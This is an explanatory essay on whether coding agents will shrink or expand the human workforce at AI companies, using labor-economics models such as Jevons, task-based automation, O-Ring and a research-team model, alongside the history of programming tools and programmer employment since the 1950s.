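# Would automating coding shrink or expand the human workforce doing AI research?

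## The question and the jobs at stake

The AI research workforce consists of the thousands of researchers and engineers who design, build, test and improve AI models at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Until early 2025 they wrote nearly all of their own code. Now they hand much of it to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's codebase in May 2026.

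Economists and AI researchers disagree about how automating coding will affect the number of people AI companies employ. A company that needs less human time for each program could let people go. Or it could use the time saved to attempt many more experiments, and then need more people to choose the experiments and interpret the results. The outcome depends partly on how much of the job is coding now.

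### What people at an AI company do

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model does badly at long calculations because its training data contains too few worked examples. Somebody has to decide whether the idea deserves staff time and compute, the computing power used to train models, run experiments and run AI agents. Somebody designs a test that compares two small models, one trained with extra worked examples and one without. Somebody writes and debugs the code that generates the examples and trains the models, and a colleague reviews it. One of the runs stalls overnight, and an engineer works out why. When the scores come back, the researcher has to judge whether the difference is real or noise and, if it is real, persuade the people planning the next large model to add worked examples to its training data.

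Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to write down all such work in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The name comes from the database of about 1,000 occupations that economists use to study automation in the United States, whose entries are too vague for this purpose: one task it lists for computer scientists is, roughly, to analyze problems and find solutions that involve computers. The new list has more than sixty tasks in six groups. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the groups one-word names:

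- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, and where to put people and compute.
- Design: research ideas, and the engineering specifications that follow from them.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and testing models, keeping the hardware healthy, and serving the finished models to users.
- Analyze: experiments, models, and work from outside the company.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

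Coding dominates only one of the six groups, though it is also part of several others. Epoch AI rates the automation of each task from 0 to 5. At 3, the AI does large parts of the task while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At 5, the AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Some tasks may disappear. For example, people write memos summarizing experiments because human colleagues need to read them, but AI systems might have other ways to share the results.

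The list describes how people do AI research now. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the mix of work could change as AI takes on more of it, with people moving toward checking that experiments were designed and run correctly.

### Automating coding and automating research

Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. Coding agents have progressed much further in engineering than in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents given the central questions of two unpublished papers completed all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions.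 *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) likewise describes current research agents as closer to engineering optimizers than to autonomous researchers.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its own targets. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

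The distinction matters for jobs because one person usually does both kinds of work. When Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers in 2024, it found that forming a hypothesis was fast, implementing it was slow, and both were crucial. Automating implementation can free most of a researcher's week without removing the reason to employ them. But if one researcher's hypotheses can keep many agents busy, the company may no longer need the colleagues who used to implement them.

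How long AI research will need human judgment is disputed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents cannot learn good research judgment by optimizing for a higher score, because much of research is deciding what would count as an answer, or recognizing that an approach has failed and starting again. Anthropic argues that this sort of judgment matters less often than people think, because breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company also suspects that research taste may be one more skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. If that is right, people will only temporarily keep the part of the job that coding agents have so far left to them.

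### Four things "shrink" can mean

People who say that AI will shrink the workforce may have any of four claims in mind.

1. Fewer people in total. This is headcount, the number of people employed, and it is what most readers will think of first.
2. Fewer people per unit of progress. The company needs less human labor for each improvement to its models, whatever happens to the number of improvements.
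3. Fewer entry-level jobs. The company may go on hiring experienced people while it stops taking on beginners.
4. A smaller human share of the effective workforce, which is human labor plus the AI labor that does equivalent work.

These can move in different directions. Take an invented company that adopts coding agents over a few years:

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Headcount | 100 | 150 |
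| Improvements to its models per year | 10 | 30 |
| People per improvement | 10 | 5 |
| Entry-level jobs | 20 | 10 |
| AI labor, in equivalent human workers | 25 | 450 |
| Human share of the effective workforce | 80% | 25% |

The company employs 50% more people than before, so anyone who counts employees will see a hiring boom. But it has half as many junior positions for graduates seeking a first job. Each improvement takes half as many people as it once did, and people now supply a quarter of the labor, down from four fifths.

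The first two measures are tied together by simple arithmetic:

$$\text{headcount} = \text{people per improvement} \times \text{number of improvements}$$

Before, the company employed 100 people (10 per improvement × 10 improvements a year), and after, it employed 150 (5 × 30). Since the people needed per improvement fell by half, the company had to more than double its improvements for headcount to grow. If it had made only 15 a year, it would have employed 75 people. Most of the disagreement about jobs is over whether the number of improvements will rise faster than the number of people needed for each one falls.

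Of these quantities, only headcount is easy to observe. There is no agreed unit of AI progress, and lines of code are a poor substitute. Anthropic warns that its own count of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Measuring the human share requires an exchange rate between human and AI work. OpenAI counts 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in its research organization. The human share would be about 24 percent if an hour of agent runtime were worth an hour of a researcher's time, but runtime alone cannot establish that it is.

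Entry-level jobs need separate treatment because companies assign work according to experience. At Anthropic, new employees typically start with tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. With experience, they receive a goal and work out the method themselves, and the most senior people decide which problems to work on. Coding agents took over the specified tasks first. They now also find the method for many goals, so jobs above entry level are exposed to automation too.

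### Three answers

The economist James Bessen (2026) argues in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that cheaper software raises the demand for developers. Besides replacing some labor, automation lowers prices, improves quality and makes new products possible, so customers want more software. The price elasticity of demand measures the strength of this response as the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If demand grows faster than output per developer, employment rises even though each piece of software takes less labor. Bessen thinks this explains why the number of American developers has kept growing since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. He says this growth could end if customers stop wanting new or better software, as happened with cloth once people had enough clothes, or if companies learn to produce software with no human labor. For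 the near future, he expects people to remain necessary to design products and verify that the software does what the design requires.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues expect automated researchers to outnumber human ones by orders of magnitude. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that better AI systems expand the effective workforce, which then builds still better systems, and that this loop could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Once AI reaches expert level, they estimate, a single company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs. They say scarce compute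 and tasks that are hard to automate, among other things, could slow the loop, but they think full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading company will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then to hundreds of thousands, almost all of it AI.

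Johan Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, thinks research teams will first grow and then shrink. Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, writes about academic teams, in which a leader supplies judgment and the other members carry out the work. AI makes each project cheaper, so the leader takes on more of them, which at first creates work for members. But AI also does a growing part of every project, and eventually it takes away more work than the extra projects create. In Fourie's model, team size can rise at most once and fall at most once. If AI can eventually do everything except the leader's part, the team shrinks to a single researcher directing machines. The team never shrinks if enough of the work can only ever be done by people. The same two opposing forces apply at AI companies, but his dates do not carry over directly, because companies differ from university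 laboratories in many ways, notably in how much money they can spend on additional projects.

These answers conflict partly because Bessen counts people, whereas Chan and colleagues compare people with machines. The invented company above fits both accounts, since its headcount rose while its human share collapsed. They disagree about what happens as the list of tasks that only people can do gets shorter. As long as every new project needs people to do some design and checking, more projects can mean more jobs. If new projects come to need almost no human work, even an enormous increase in research would add few jobs, and Bessen's mechanism would stop operating for the reason he gives.

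Bessen's evidence also fits AI companies imperfectly, because he studies software as a product that customers buy. An AI company uses much of its code internally to improve its own models, so the relevant demand is the company's own demand for more research. That demand may be larger than any customer's, given the race between the leading companies, but the supply of compute limits how much research they can do.

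### Why the answer matters

Forecasters want to know how close AI is to doing AI research by itself, and staffing is one of the few signs that outsiders can see. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the number of researchers at leading AI companies, which third parties can estimate from sources such as LinkedIn. A fall could mean that a few people with AI assistance now do what many used to do. Stable or rising numbers are harder to interpret. Researchers may become more valuable just before full automation, because AI makes each of them more productive while some essential task still needs a human. A company could therefore be hiring quickly when it is one automated task away from needing hardly any researchers. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the measured extent of automation.

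Staffing also affects how well people can oversee the development of AI. Chan and colleagues define oversight as requiring people to understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-written code for errors. Fewer researchers means less human labor for that checking. If the cuts were very deep, a handful of people could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities, with few others in a position to challenge them. Oversight might weaken even at a growing company. The invented company, for example, has 50 percent more staff but three times as many improvements to examine.

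Automation could also help with oversight. It frees researchers from routine work, and agents leave detailed logs that people can inspect more closely than they could inspect a colleague's daily work. The same paper cautions that companies may instead use the freed time to make their models more capable, and that people who no longer work directly with the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

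Fourie suggests that researchers may acquire their judgment by doing the work that AI now takes over. If so, a company that stops hiring for entry-level jobs saves money at first but later runs short of the experienced people it relies on to choose what to research and to notice AI's mistakes.

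## When cheaper coding creates jobs and when it removes them

Bessen's argument that cheaper software can mean more developers holds only under a certain condition, which a little algebra makes exact. Suppose a developer earns a wage $w$ and produces $A$ units of software a year, and labor is the only cost. Each unit then costs $w/A$. If competition keeps the price equal to the cost, customers buy

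$$Q = k\left(\frac{w}{A}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand and $k$ reflects the size of the market. Producing that much takes $L = Q/A$ developers, so

$$L = k\,w^{-\varepsilon}A^{\varepsilon-1}$$

With wages and the size of the market fixed, employment is proportional to $A^{\varepsilon-1}$. Doubling productivity $A$ multiplies the number of jobs by 1.41 if the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, and by 0.71 if it is 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, productivity doesn't affect the number of jobs. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, gives an extreme example in which ten workers make one calculator a day each, and then each becomes able to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm keeps one worker.

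For an AI company's own research, the price is what the company spends to get one more improvement to its models, and the elasticity measures how much more research it does when that price falls. A company that spends a fixed sum on researchers' pay has an elasticity of exactly 1. Its researchers achieve more, but their number stays the same. It will hire more only if it decides that cheaper research justifies a bigger budget.

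Productivity in this formula also covers more than coding speed. If coding takes half the hours behind each improvement, even an agent that writes all the code instantly can only double $A$.

### Coal, windmills and workers

When the elasticity exceeds 1, using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it, which economists call the Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described it in *The Coal Question* in 1865, when Britain feared running out of coal and some people hoped that better engines would make the supply last longer. He called this hope "wholly a confusion of ideas". He wrote that the coal an industry burns is the number of works multiplied by the average amount burned in each. When a blast furnace needs less coal to make iron, profits rise, new capital comes in and iron gets cheaper. People then buy more iron, until the additional furnaces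 burn more coal than the old ones saved.

His best example was Scotland, where the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount while total coal consumption rose tenfold. Scottish ironmakers must therefore have been producing more than thirty times as much iron. Better furnaces were not the only cause, because railways and steamships were also raising demand for iron in the same period.

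Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applies the paradox to professional work in his "Jevons employment effect", which substitutes labor for coal (Angelo, 2026, *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*). Jevons himself began with labor. He took it as well known that new machinery puts laborers out of work for a time but eventually increases employment, and he cited seamstresses, whose wages had often risen with the sewing machine. He then argued that the same principle applied even more strongly to coal. He conceded that it might fail within a single branch of industry, in which case growth in other branches would make up the difference. AI research is a single branch, so its workforce could shrink even if Jevons was right about the economy as a whole.

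The inference from coal to workers is disputed because steam engines replaced older sources of power as well as burning fuel. Jevons noted that windmills for grinding corn kept working until they burned down or wore out, but nobody rebuilt them because steam mills took over the work. In British textile factories in 1856, steam already supplied about 138,000 horsepower and water about 24,000. Coal was not replaced in this way because it had no rival. Jevons considered wind, tides, electricity, hydrogen, timber, peat and petroleum and concluded that none of them could take its place.

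AI does compete with human labor. In *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (2026), the economist Brad DeLong illustrates this with the steam engine, which made coal owners rich and horse breeders poor. He quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who advises workers to ask whether they are coal or a horse.

Some optimists accept this limit. David Oks, quoted in *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, expects growing demand to absorb many gains in efficiency "as long as humans are complementary to the production process". One reader of that essay replied that people may find endless new uses for intelligence but have AI do the work. Stephan Schmidt (2026), who writes for technology executives, expects this in software. He thinks companies are short of ideas rather than developers, and that much of the new software will come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who never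 employed a developer and never will. Something similar could happen inside an AI company if researchers who used to ask engineers for software start directing agents themselves.

### Displacement and the productivity effect

A researcher's job contains many tasks, and automation can raise the demand for human labor in some of them while replacing it in others. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) analyze automation task by task in *Automation and New Tasks*. When machines take over people's tasks, labor's share of the value produced falls (the displacement effect). But automation also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it, which raises the demand for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks can also appear, such as reading the logs that agents produce.

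Suppose AI does half of the tasks needed to make a product, at a tenth of the human cost. The product now costs 55 percent of what it did. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, sales rise to 2.45 times their old level. People still do half of the work on each unit, so the number of jobs rises by 23 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by only 35 percent and a third of the jobs disappear.

If AI takes over 99 percent of the tasks and the elasticity stays at the higher value, the product costs about 11 percent of what it did and sales are 28 times as high. But people do only a hundredth of the work in each unit, so nearly three quarters of the jobs disappear.

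An elasticity above 1 is not enough to protect jobs when AI does the work. It was enough in the simple formula because the price could fall without limit as people became more productive. But the price cannot fall below the cost of the AI, so sales eventually stop growing, while the human labor in each unit can keep shrinking to zero.

### When the remaining tasks become more valuable

The analysis so far assumes that an hour saved on debugging has no effect on how well a researcher does anything else. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, drops that assumption. It considers products that require many tasks and defines the quality of each task as the share of the product's maximum value that remains after it. These shares multiply, so a product with ten tasks at 95 percent quality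 each keeps 60 percent of its maximum value, while one with ten tasks at 99 percent keeps 90 percent. One bad task can therefore ruin the rest. For example, flawless code is worth little if the researcher has accidentally trained the model on the test questions.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who has a fixed amount of time to divide among $n$ tasks. If AI takes over $k$ of them, the worker can spend more time on each of the others and do them better. They call this the focus mechanism. In the version that Imas's newsletter sets out, the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it. Output then rises whenever

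$$\frac{\theta}{q_0} > \left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the AI's work and $q_0$ is the quality that the worker used to achieve.

Suppose a researcher divides her time equally among six tasks, and AI takes over three of them. She now has twice as long for each of the other three and does each twice as well. If the AI matches her old quality, her output is eight times as high (2 × 2 × 2). Output would rise even if the AI did its three tasks only slightly more than half as well as she did.

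That result relies heavily on the assumption about time. A researcher who spends two days instead of one choosing an experiment probably does not choose one twice as good. The gain is also in output per person, so its effect on headcount still depends on demand. If output per researcher did rise eightfold, the formula at the start would give 2.8 times as many jobs at an elasticity of 1.5 and 0.35 times as many at an elasticity of 0.5. Gans and Goldfarb's own conclusion is about pay. They argue that labor income can rise under partial automation because the remaining human tasks become more valuable.

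Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) discusses a remark by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans thinks this can happen, for instance when lawyers who no longer review documents give more thought to strategy and attract more clients. But people may instead have less legal work to do. Companies can also redraw jobs, and he expects this to happen quickly in software, where firms may separate oversight from technical work. If demand for research did not grow, a company could combine the remaining tenth of ten people's jobs into one job.

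The incentive to automate also grows as fewer tasks remain in a job. Imas's newsletter gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. Automating it saves the company the worker's whole salary if it is the only task left, but the company must still pay the worker if nineteen other tasks remain. One reader pointed out that such jobs may therefore disappear suddenly. AI companies have another reason to automate the last tasks in a researcher's job, because they can use the result to speed up their own research and also sell it.

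People may lose even tasks that they do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighboring steps as a chain. For example, an agent might write a training script, launch the run, read the error messages and fix the script. Even if an engineer reads error messages better, it can be cheaper to leave that step to the agent than to hand the work back and forth. In the paper's data on existing automation, AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the steps next to it. A list of the tasks that people still do better than AI therefore overstates how much work will remain for them.

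### Who gives advice and who does routine work

Research organizations also have junior and senior people, and AI may affect them differently. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model an economy in which people differ in knowledge, measured by the fraction of problems they can solve. The less knowledgeable become workers, who take on problems as they come. The more knowledgeable become solvers, who help when a worker gets stuck. If workers can solve a fraction $z$ of their problems and each request for help takes up $h$ of a solver's time, one solver can support

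$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers. When $h$ is one half, a solver can support four workers who each solve half of their problems, or ten who each solve 80 percent.

AI enters this economy as a large number of identical agents with the same level of knowledge. What happens next depends on that level:

- Basic AI knows as much as someone who used to be a worker. It makes routine work cheap, which raises the demand for solvers, and some workers move up to become solvers.
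- Advanced AI knows as much as someone who used to be a solver. It makes expert help cheap, which raises the demand for workers, and some solvers move down to routine work.

In a 2024 version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs also found that basic AI leads to smaller firms and advanced AI to larger ones.

Coding agents that only carry out tasks someone else has specified resemble basic AI, and engineers who switch from writing code to directing agents are moving up, as the model predicts. If agents come to match senior researchers' knowledge, the model predicts that people who now solve the hardest problems will move down to more routine work, with advice from AI.

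The effect on beginners depends on whether AI can work alone. Ide and Talamàs find that AI that only gives advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. AI that can also do the work itself helps the most knowledgeable people most, because they can direct its work. Studies in which AI assistants helped novices more than experts may therefore not apply to coding agents, which do the work themselves, because most of those assistants only gave advice.

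Nobody becomes unemployed in the main version of the model, but only because Ide and Talamàs assume there are more problems worth working on than people and AI together can handle. In an extension, they let compute become so plentiful that AI runs out of such problems. Everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people continue with the problems it cannot solve. An AI company with more ideas for experiments than it can run is closer to the main version. But the model explains who does which work across a whole economy, not how many people one company employs.

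### Fourie's model of a research team

Fourie's model of the research team is more useful for headcount because it combines displacement and the productivity effect in one formula. Its distinction between the leader's judgment and the team's execution is common in this literature. For example, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) treat software and similar tools as substitutes for skill in carrying out work, which may or may not make judgment more valuable.

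The leader has judgment of quality $C$ and a fixed amount of attention. Each project combines a quantity of execution $E$, such as coding, collecting data and running experiments, with a share $t$ of the leader's attention:

$$y = E^{\beta}(Ct)^{1-\beta}$$

The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output depends on execution. The leader does best by giving each project attention in proportion to its size. The laboratory's total output is then $C^{1-\beta}X^{\beta}$, where $X$ is total execution. If $\beta$ is 0.6, doubling execution multiplies output by only about 1.5, because the leader's attention is spread more thinly.

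Execution consists of many tasks. AI performs the automated share $s$ and team members do the rest. Let a task cost 1 when a person does it and $r$ when AI does it. Here $r$ is the price of AI relative to human labor. Models of AI that speeds up its own development use the same letter for returns to research effort, an unrelated quantity. A unit of execution costs

$$c = 1-(1-r)s$$

The laboratory keeps adding execution until one more unit would cost more than it is worth. The amount it settles on is proportional to $c^{-1/(1-\beta)}$. People do the fraction $1-s$ of this work, so the number of team members, relative to the number before automation, is

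$$\frac{m}{m_0} = (1-s)\,\bigl[1-(1-r)s\bigr]^{-1/(1-\beta)}$$

The first factor is displacement, which shrinks the team. The second is the productivity effect, which enlarges it. Their product has at most one peak. If AI can eventually perform every task and $r$ is less than $\beta$, the team is largest when the automated share reaches

$$s^* = \frac{\beta-r}{\beta(1-r)}$$

If $r$ is equal to $\beta$ or greater, AI saves too little money to pay for much additional research, and the team never grows.

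The table shows the case where $\beta$ is 0.6, AI costs a tenth as much as a person, and AI can eventually do everything except the leader's part. All figures except those in the first column are relative to the start.

| Automated share | Cost of a unit of execution | Amount of execution | Team members |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 24 | 4.8 |
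| 93% (peak) | 0.17 | 88 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 316 | 0 |

The team grows through most of the automation process and then shrinks very fast. It is still two and a half times its original size when AI performs 99 percent of the tasks, and it falls below its original size only at about 99.7 percent.

The early growth comes from an assumption about demand. The exponent $1/(1-\beta)$ is the elasticity of the laboratory's demand for execution. It is 2.5 in this example and exceeds 1 for every permitted value of $\beta$. Fourie's laboratory therefore always satisfies Jevons's condition, but its team can still disappear.

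In this example, the team never shrinks if at least 7.4 percent of tasks will always need people. If 10 percent always will, the team would end up more than six times its original size. Forecasters who disagree only slightly about what AI will eventually be able to do can therefore reach opposite conclusions, with one predicting lasting growth and another predicting collapse.

### Forecast dates and authorship data

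To date the peak, Fourie needs to know how fast the automated share will rise. He uses measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, of the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. He assumes that AI covers half of the automatable research tasks when this length equals that of the median research task. For AI to cover 93 percent, the length must be 12.5 times that of the median task.

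He does not claim to know the inputs precisely, so he draws each of them at random from a range and repeats the calculation 20,000 times. His $\beta$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, his relative price of AI between 0.05 and 0.20, and his median research task between 2 and 24 hours. The team peaks at a median automated share of 91 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 75 to 97 percent. The dates depend on how quickly researchers adopt AI:

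| Assumption about adoption | Median date of peak | 90 percent interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immediate | early 2027 | mid-2026 to early 2028 |
| Complete, after a lag of 6 to 24 months | mid-2028 | mid-2027 to mid-2029 |
| Stops somewhere between 80 and 100 percent of tasks | mid-2028, if there is a peak | mid-2027 to early 2030 |

In the last case, half of the simulations have no peak. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the model were certainly correct and results from software tasks certainly carried over to research tasks. The forecast applies to teams whose work AI can do entirely, and Fourie names algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science as the fields to watch.

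The data so far neither support the model nor count against it. At low levels of automation, the model implies that teams should grow faster in fields with less physical work, because AI can take over more of the work there. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints (papers posted before journal publication) and compared the number of authors per paper between researchers who did more physical work and those who did less. Through December 2025 he found no detectable difference. The estimate (0.19) was slightly opposite to the model's prediction but smaller than its standard error (0.26). Counting papers per researcher gave no clear result either.

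Fourie regards this as a baseline from before the technology spread. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, only 20 percent used coding agents regularly, and most of the growth had come since late December 2025. Since teams form well before their papers appear, he expected no visible response until the second half of 2026 at the earliest. His explanation is reasonable, but a model in which AI has no effect on team size would fit data from before the change just as well as his does. He will test his model on records through the end of 2029.

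### Applying the model to AI companies

Fourie holds wages, the price of AI and the number of leaders fixed, but each is likely to change at an AI company.

Higher wages could offset much of the productivity gain. If companies compete for a limited number of experienced researchers, higher demand may raise researchers' pay instead of their number. In the formula at the start of the section, the cost of an improvement does not change if productivity and wages both double. The company then buys as many improvements as before but needs half as many people to make them.

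If AI became cheaper, the peak would come later and be higher. If AI cost a twentieth as much as a person instead of a tenth, the team in the example would peak at more than seventeen times its original size, at 96 percent automation. Scarce compute could instead raise the price of AI.

The number of leaders might grow too. An engineer who used to implement other people's ideas could choose her own experiments and direct her own agents. Headcount could then hold steady even if AI did all the execution, provided there were enough good experiments and compute for the new leaders. But if AI acquires research judgment, as Anthropic suspects it may, even the one job that always survives in Fourie's model would be at risk.

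The assumption about money probably matters most. Fourie's laboratory can always pay for more execution when the additional output is worth more than it costs, so its funding follows its output. In the worked example, the team grows to 6.5 times its original size only because total spending on human and AI labor grows to about 15 times its original level. With a fixed budget, the same costs give a very different result:

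| Automated share | Spending in Fourie's example | Team members in Fourie's example | Team members with a fixed budget |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 4.8 | 0.71 |
| 93% | 15 | 6.5 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 28 | 2.5 | 0.09 |

If a company's budget is fixed, its human team shrinks from the start, because automating each task shifts some spending from people to AI. To keep its original headcount, the company would need to spend 2.3 times as much on human and AI labor as it originally did at 93 percent automation, and 11 times as much at 99 percent.

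A university laboratory on a fixed grant could not come close to that. AI companies can raise money from investors and customers, and competition gives them a reason to spend it on research. But they can also spend it on compute for training and experiments, so even a rapidly growing research budget might not pay for more researchers.

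## Programming tools and the number of programmers since the 1950s

In the early 1960s General Electric marketed a compiler called G-WIZ, claiming that it would eliminate the need for programmers because managers could now write programs themselves. The historians Ensmenger and Aspray, in *Software as Labor Process*, found similar claims for Fortran and COBOL, the two most successful programming languages of the time. People have repeated the prediction for one new tool after another, and so far it has been wrong. The United States had a few thousand computing jobs in the early 1950s, and it now has about 2.5 million software developers alone.

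The growth in the number of programmers since the 1950s is a good reason to expect coding agents to create jobs only if better tools caused it. The number could also have risen for other reasons while the tools reduced the work in each program.

### Machine code, assemblers and compilers

The first programmers wrote instructions as numbers. To add two values on the UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, a programmer wrote the numeric code for addition and the numeric addresses of the memory locations involved, and had to remember which locations were already in use. Assemblers took over part of this work by letting people write names instead of numbers. But a programmer still generally had to write one line for every instruction the computer carried out, according to the Computer History Museum's *Higher Level Languages*.

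In the early 1950s, Grace Hopper wrote A-0, often called the first compiler. A compiler translates a program from a form that suits people into machine code. With A-0, the programmer listed short call-words, and the compiler fetched the matching pieces of code from a library and ran them in order. Zepcevski (2012), in *Complexity & Verification*, cites a calculation that A-0 made programming a basic equation eighteen times more efficient. However, the finished program took a minute longer to run than a hand-coded one, which mattered if it had to run many times. According to Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, Hopper's managers and colleagues at first thought automatic programming was crazy and feared it would make programmers obsolete.

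Compilers made one job obsolete, that of the "coding clerk," who converted a programmer's detailed instructions into machine code. *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958), a federal career guide, listed coding clerk and programmer as separate occupations. Many companies already had no coding clerks because their programmers did the converting themselves.

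This division of labor had never worked well. In the late 1940s the mathematicians Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann split programming into six steps. A scientist would do the first five, from stating the problem mathematically to working out how the machine would execute the calculation, and a coder would do the last. But according to Ensmenger and Aspray, coders often had to redo the analysis before they could finish the code, and some scientists ended up leaving all six steps to them.

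### Fortran, COBOL and the "software crisis"

A team at IBM developed Fortran in the mid-1950s, which let scientists write programs in something close to ordinary mathematical formulas. According to Haldar, a program that took 1,000 assembly instructions might take about 50 Fortran statements. Haldar also cites a 1958 survey which found that the Fortran compiler had produced more than half of the code running on IBM computers. COBOL similarly let people write business programs in a language that resembled English. The US Department of Defense recommended it for its own projects, which helped it spread.

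Writing a twentieth as many lines doesn't make a programmer twenty times as productive, because somebody still has to work out what the lines should do. The computer scientist Willis Ware complained in 1965 that no improvement in programming languages would shorten "the thinking, the analysis, that is inherent in the programming process".

Nobody knows exactly how many programmers there were in the 1950s and 1960s. Zepcevski uses an estimate of 10,000 computing professionals in 1955 and 30,000 in 1960, but notes that another historian puts the number of programmers at 1,400 in 1959 and 120,000 in 1966. Employers could not find enough of them. A widely quoted 1967 study counted 100,000 programmers and an immediate need for at least 50,000 more. Some New York firms outsourced work to inmates at Sing Sing prison.

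People in the industry called the resulting delays, overruns and bad software the "software crisis", and Ensmenger and Aspray interpret it largely as a labor shortage. Employers mostly lacked good programmers. An early study at IBM suggested that exceptional programmers were ten times as efficient as average ones, and by 1968 a professional group was warning of a surplus of poorly trained people. Salaries rose quickly and labor made up most of the cost of software, so managers had a strong motive to believe in any tool sold as a way to free them from programmers. IBM's advertising for its language PL/1 featured a young woman called Susie Meyers, who could supposedly handle both business and scientific programs with no previous experience.

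Some critics also believed the promises. The sociologist Philip Kraft argued in 1977 that managers were breaking programming into simple routines so that they could use cheaper labor and eventually machines. About three decades later, *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, a column in a computing magazine, judged most of his predictions wrong, mainly because building software had remained so complex. Ensmenger and Aspray similarly argue that Kraft accurately described what many managers wanted but mistook it for what they had achieved.

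### A forecast from 1974 and the tools of the 1980s

*Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974) contains predictions about tools and jobs that are specific enough to check, which such predictions usually are not. It was based on interviews with seven leading computer manufacturers and a survey of computer users, conducted for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The manufacturers generally expected better software to reduce the demand for programmers, because customers would buy packaged programs, people with no training would use simpler languages, and there would be "software that can write software".

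The study predicted slower growth, from 176,000 programmers in 1970 to 250,000 in 1980. The actual number in 1980 was 341,000 (Leon 1982, *Occupational winners and losers*). The number of systems analysts, who worked out what a program should do before anyone wrote it, grew even faster, from 74,000 in 1972 to 201,000 in 1980. The forecast and the outcome come from different kinds of data, but the two sources have similar numbers of programmers in the early 1970s, so the method of counting probably does not explain the whole gap.

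Many of the tools the manufacturers had in mind arrived anyway. With a fourth-generation language, the user describes the data or report she wants and the software works out the steps. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is the best-known example. CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools covered design documents as well as code. An analyst drew diagrams of a system, and the tool generated parts of the program from them. The promise was again that people outside the programming department could get what they needed without waiting for a programmer. The productivity gain is hard to state as a single number, because these tools made some programs trivial to write and hardly helped with others.

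In the government's household survey, the number of computer systems analysts and scientists kept growing, from 276,000 in 1983 to 679,000 in 1991 and 1.81 million in 2001 (*Employed persons 16 years and older, by detailed occupation* gives the full series).

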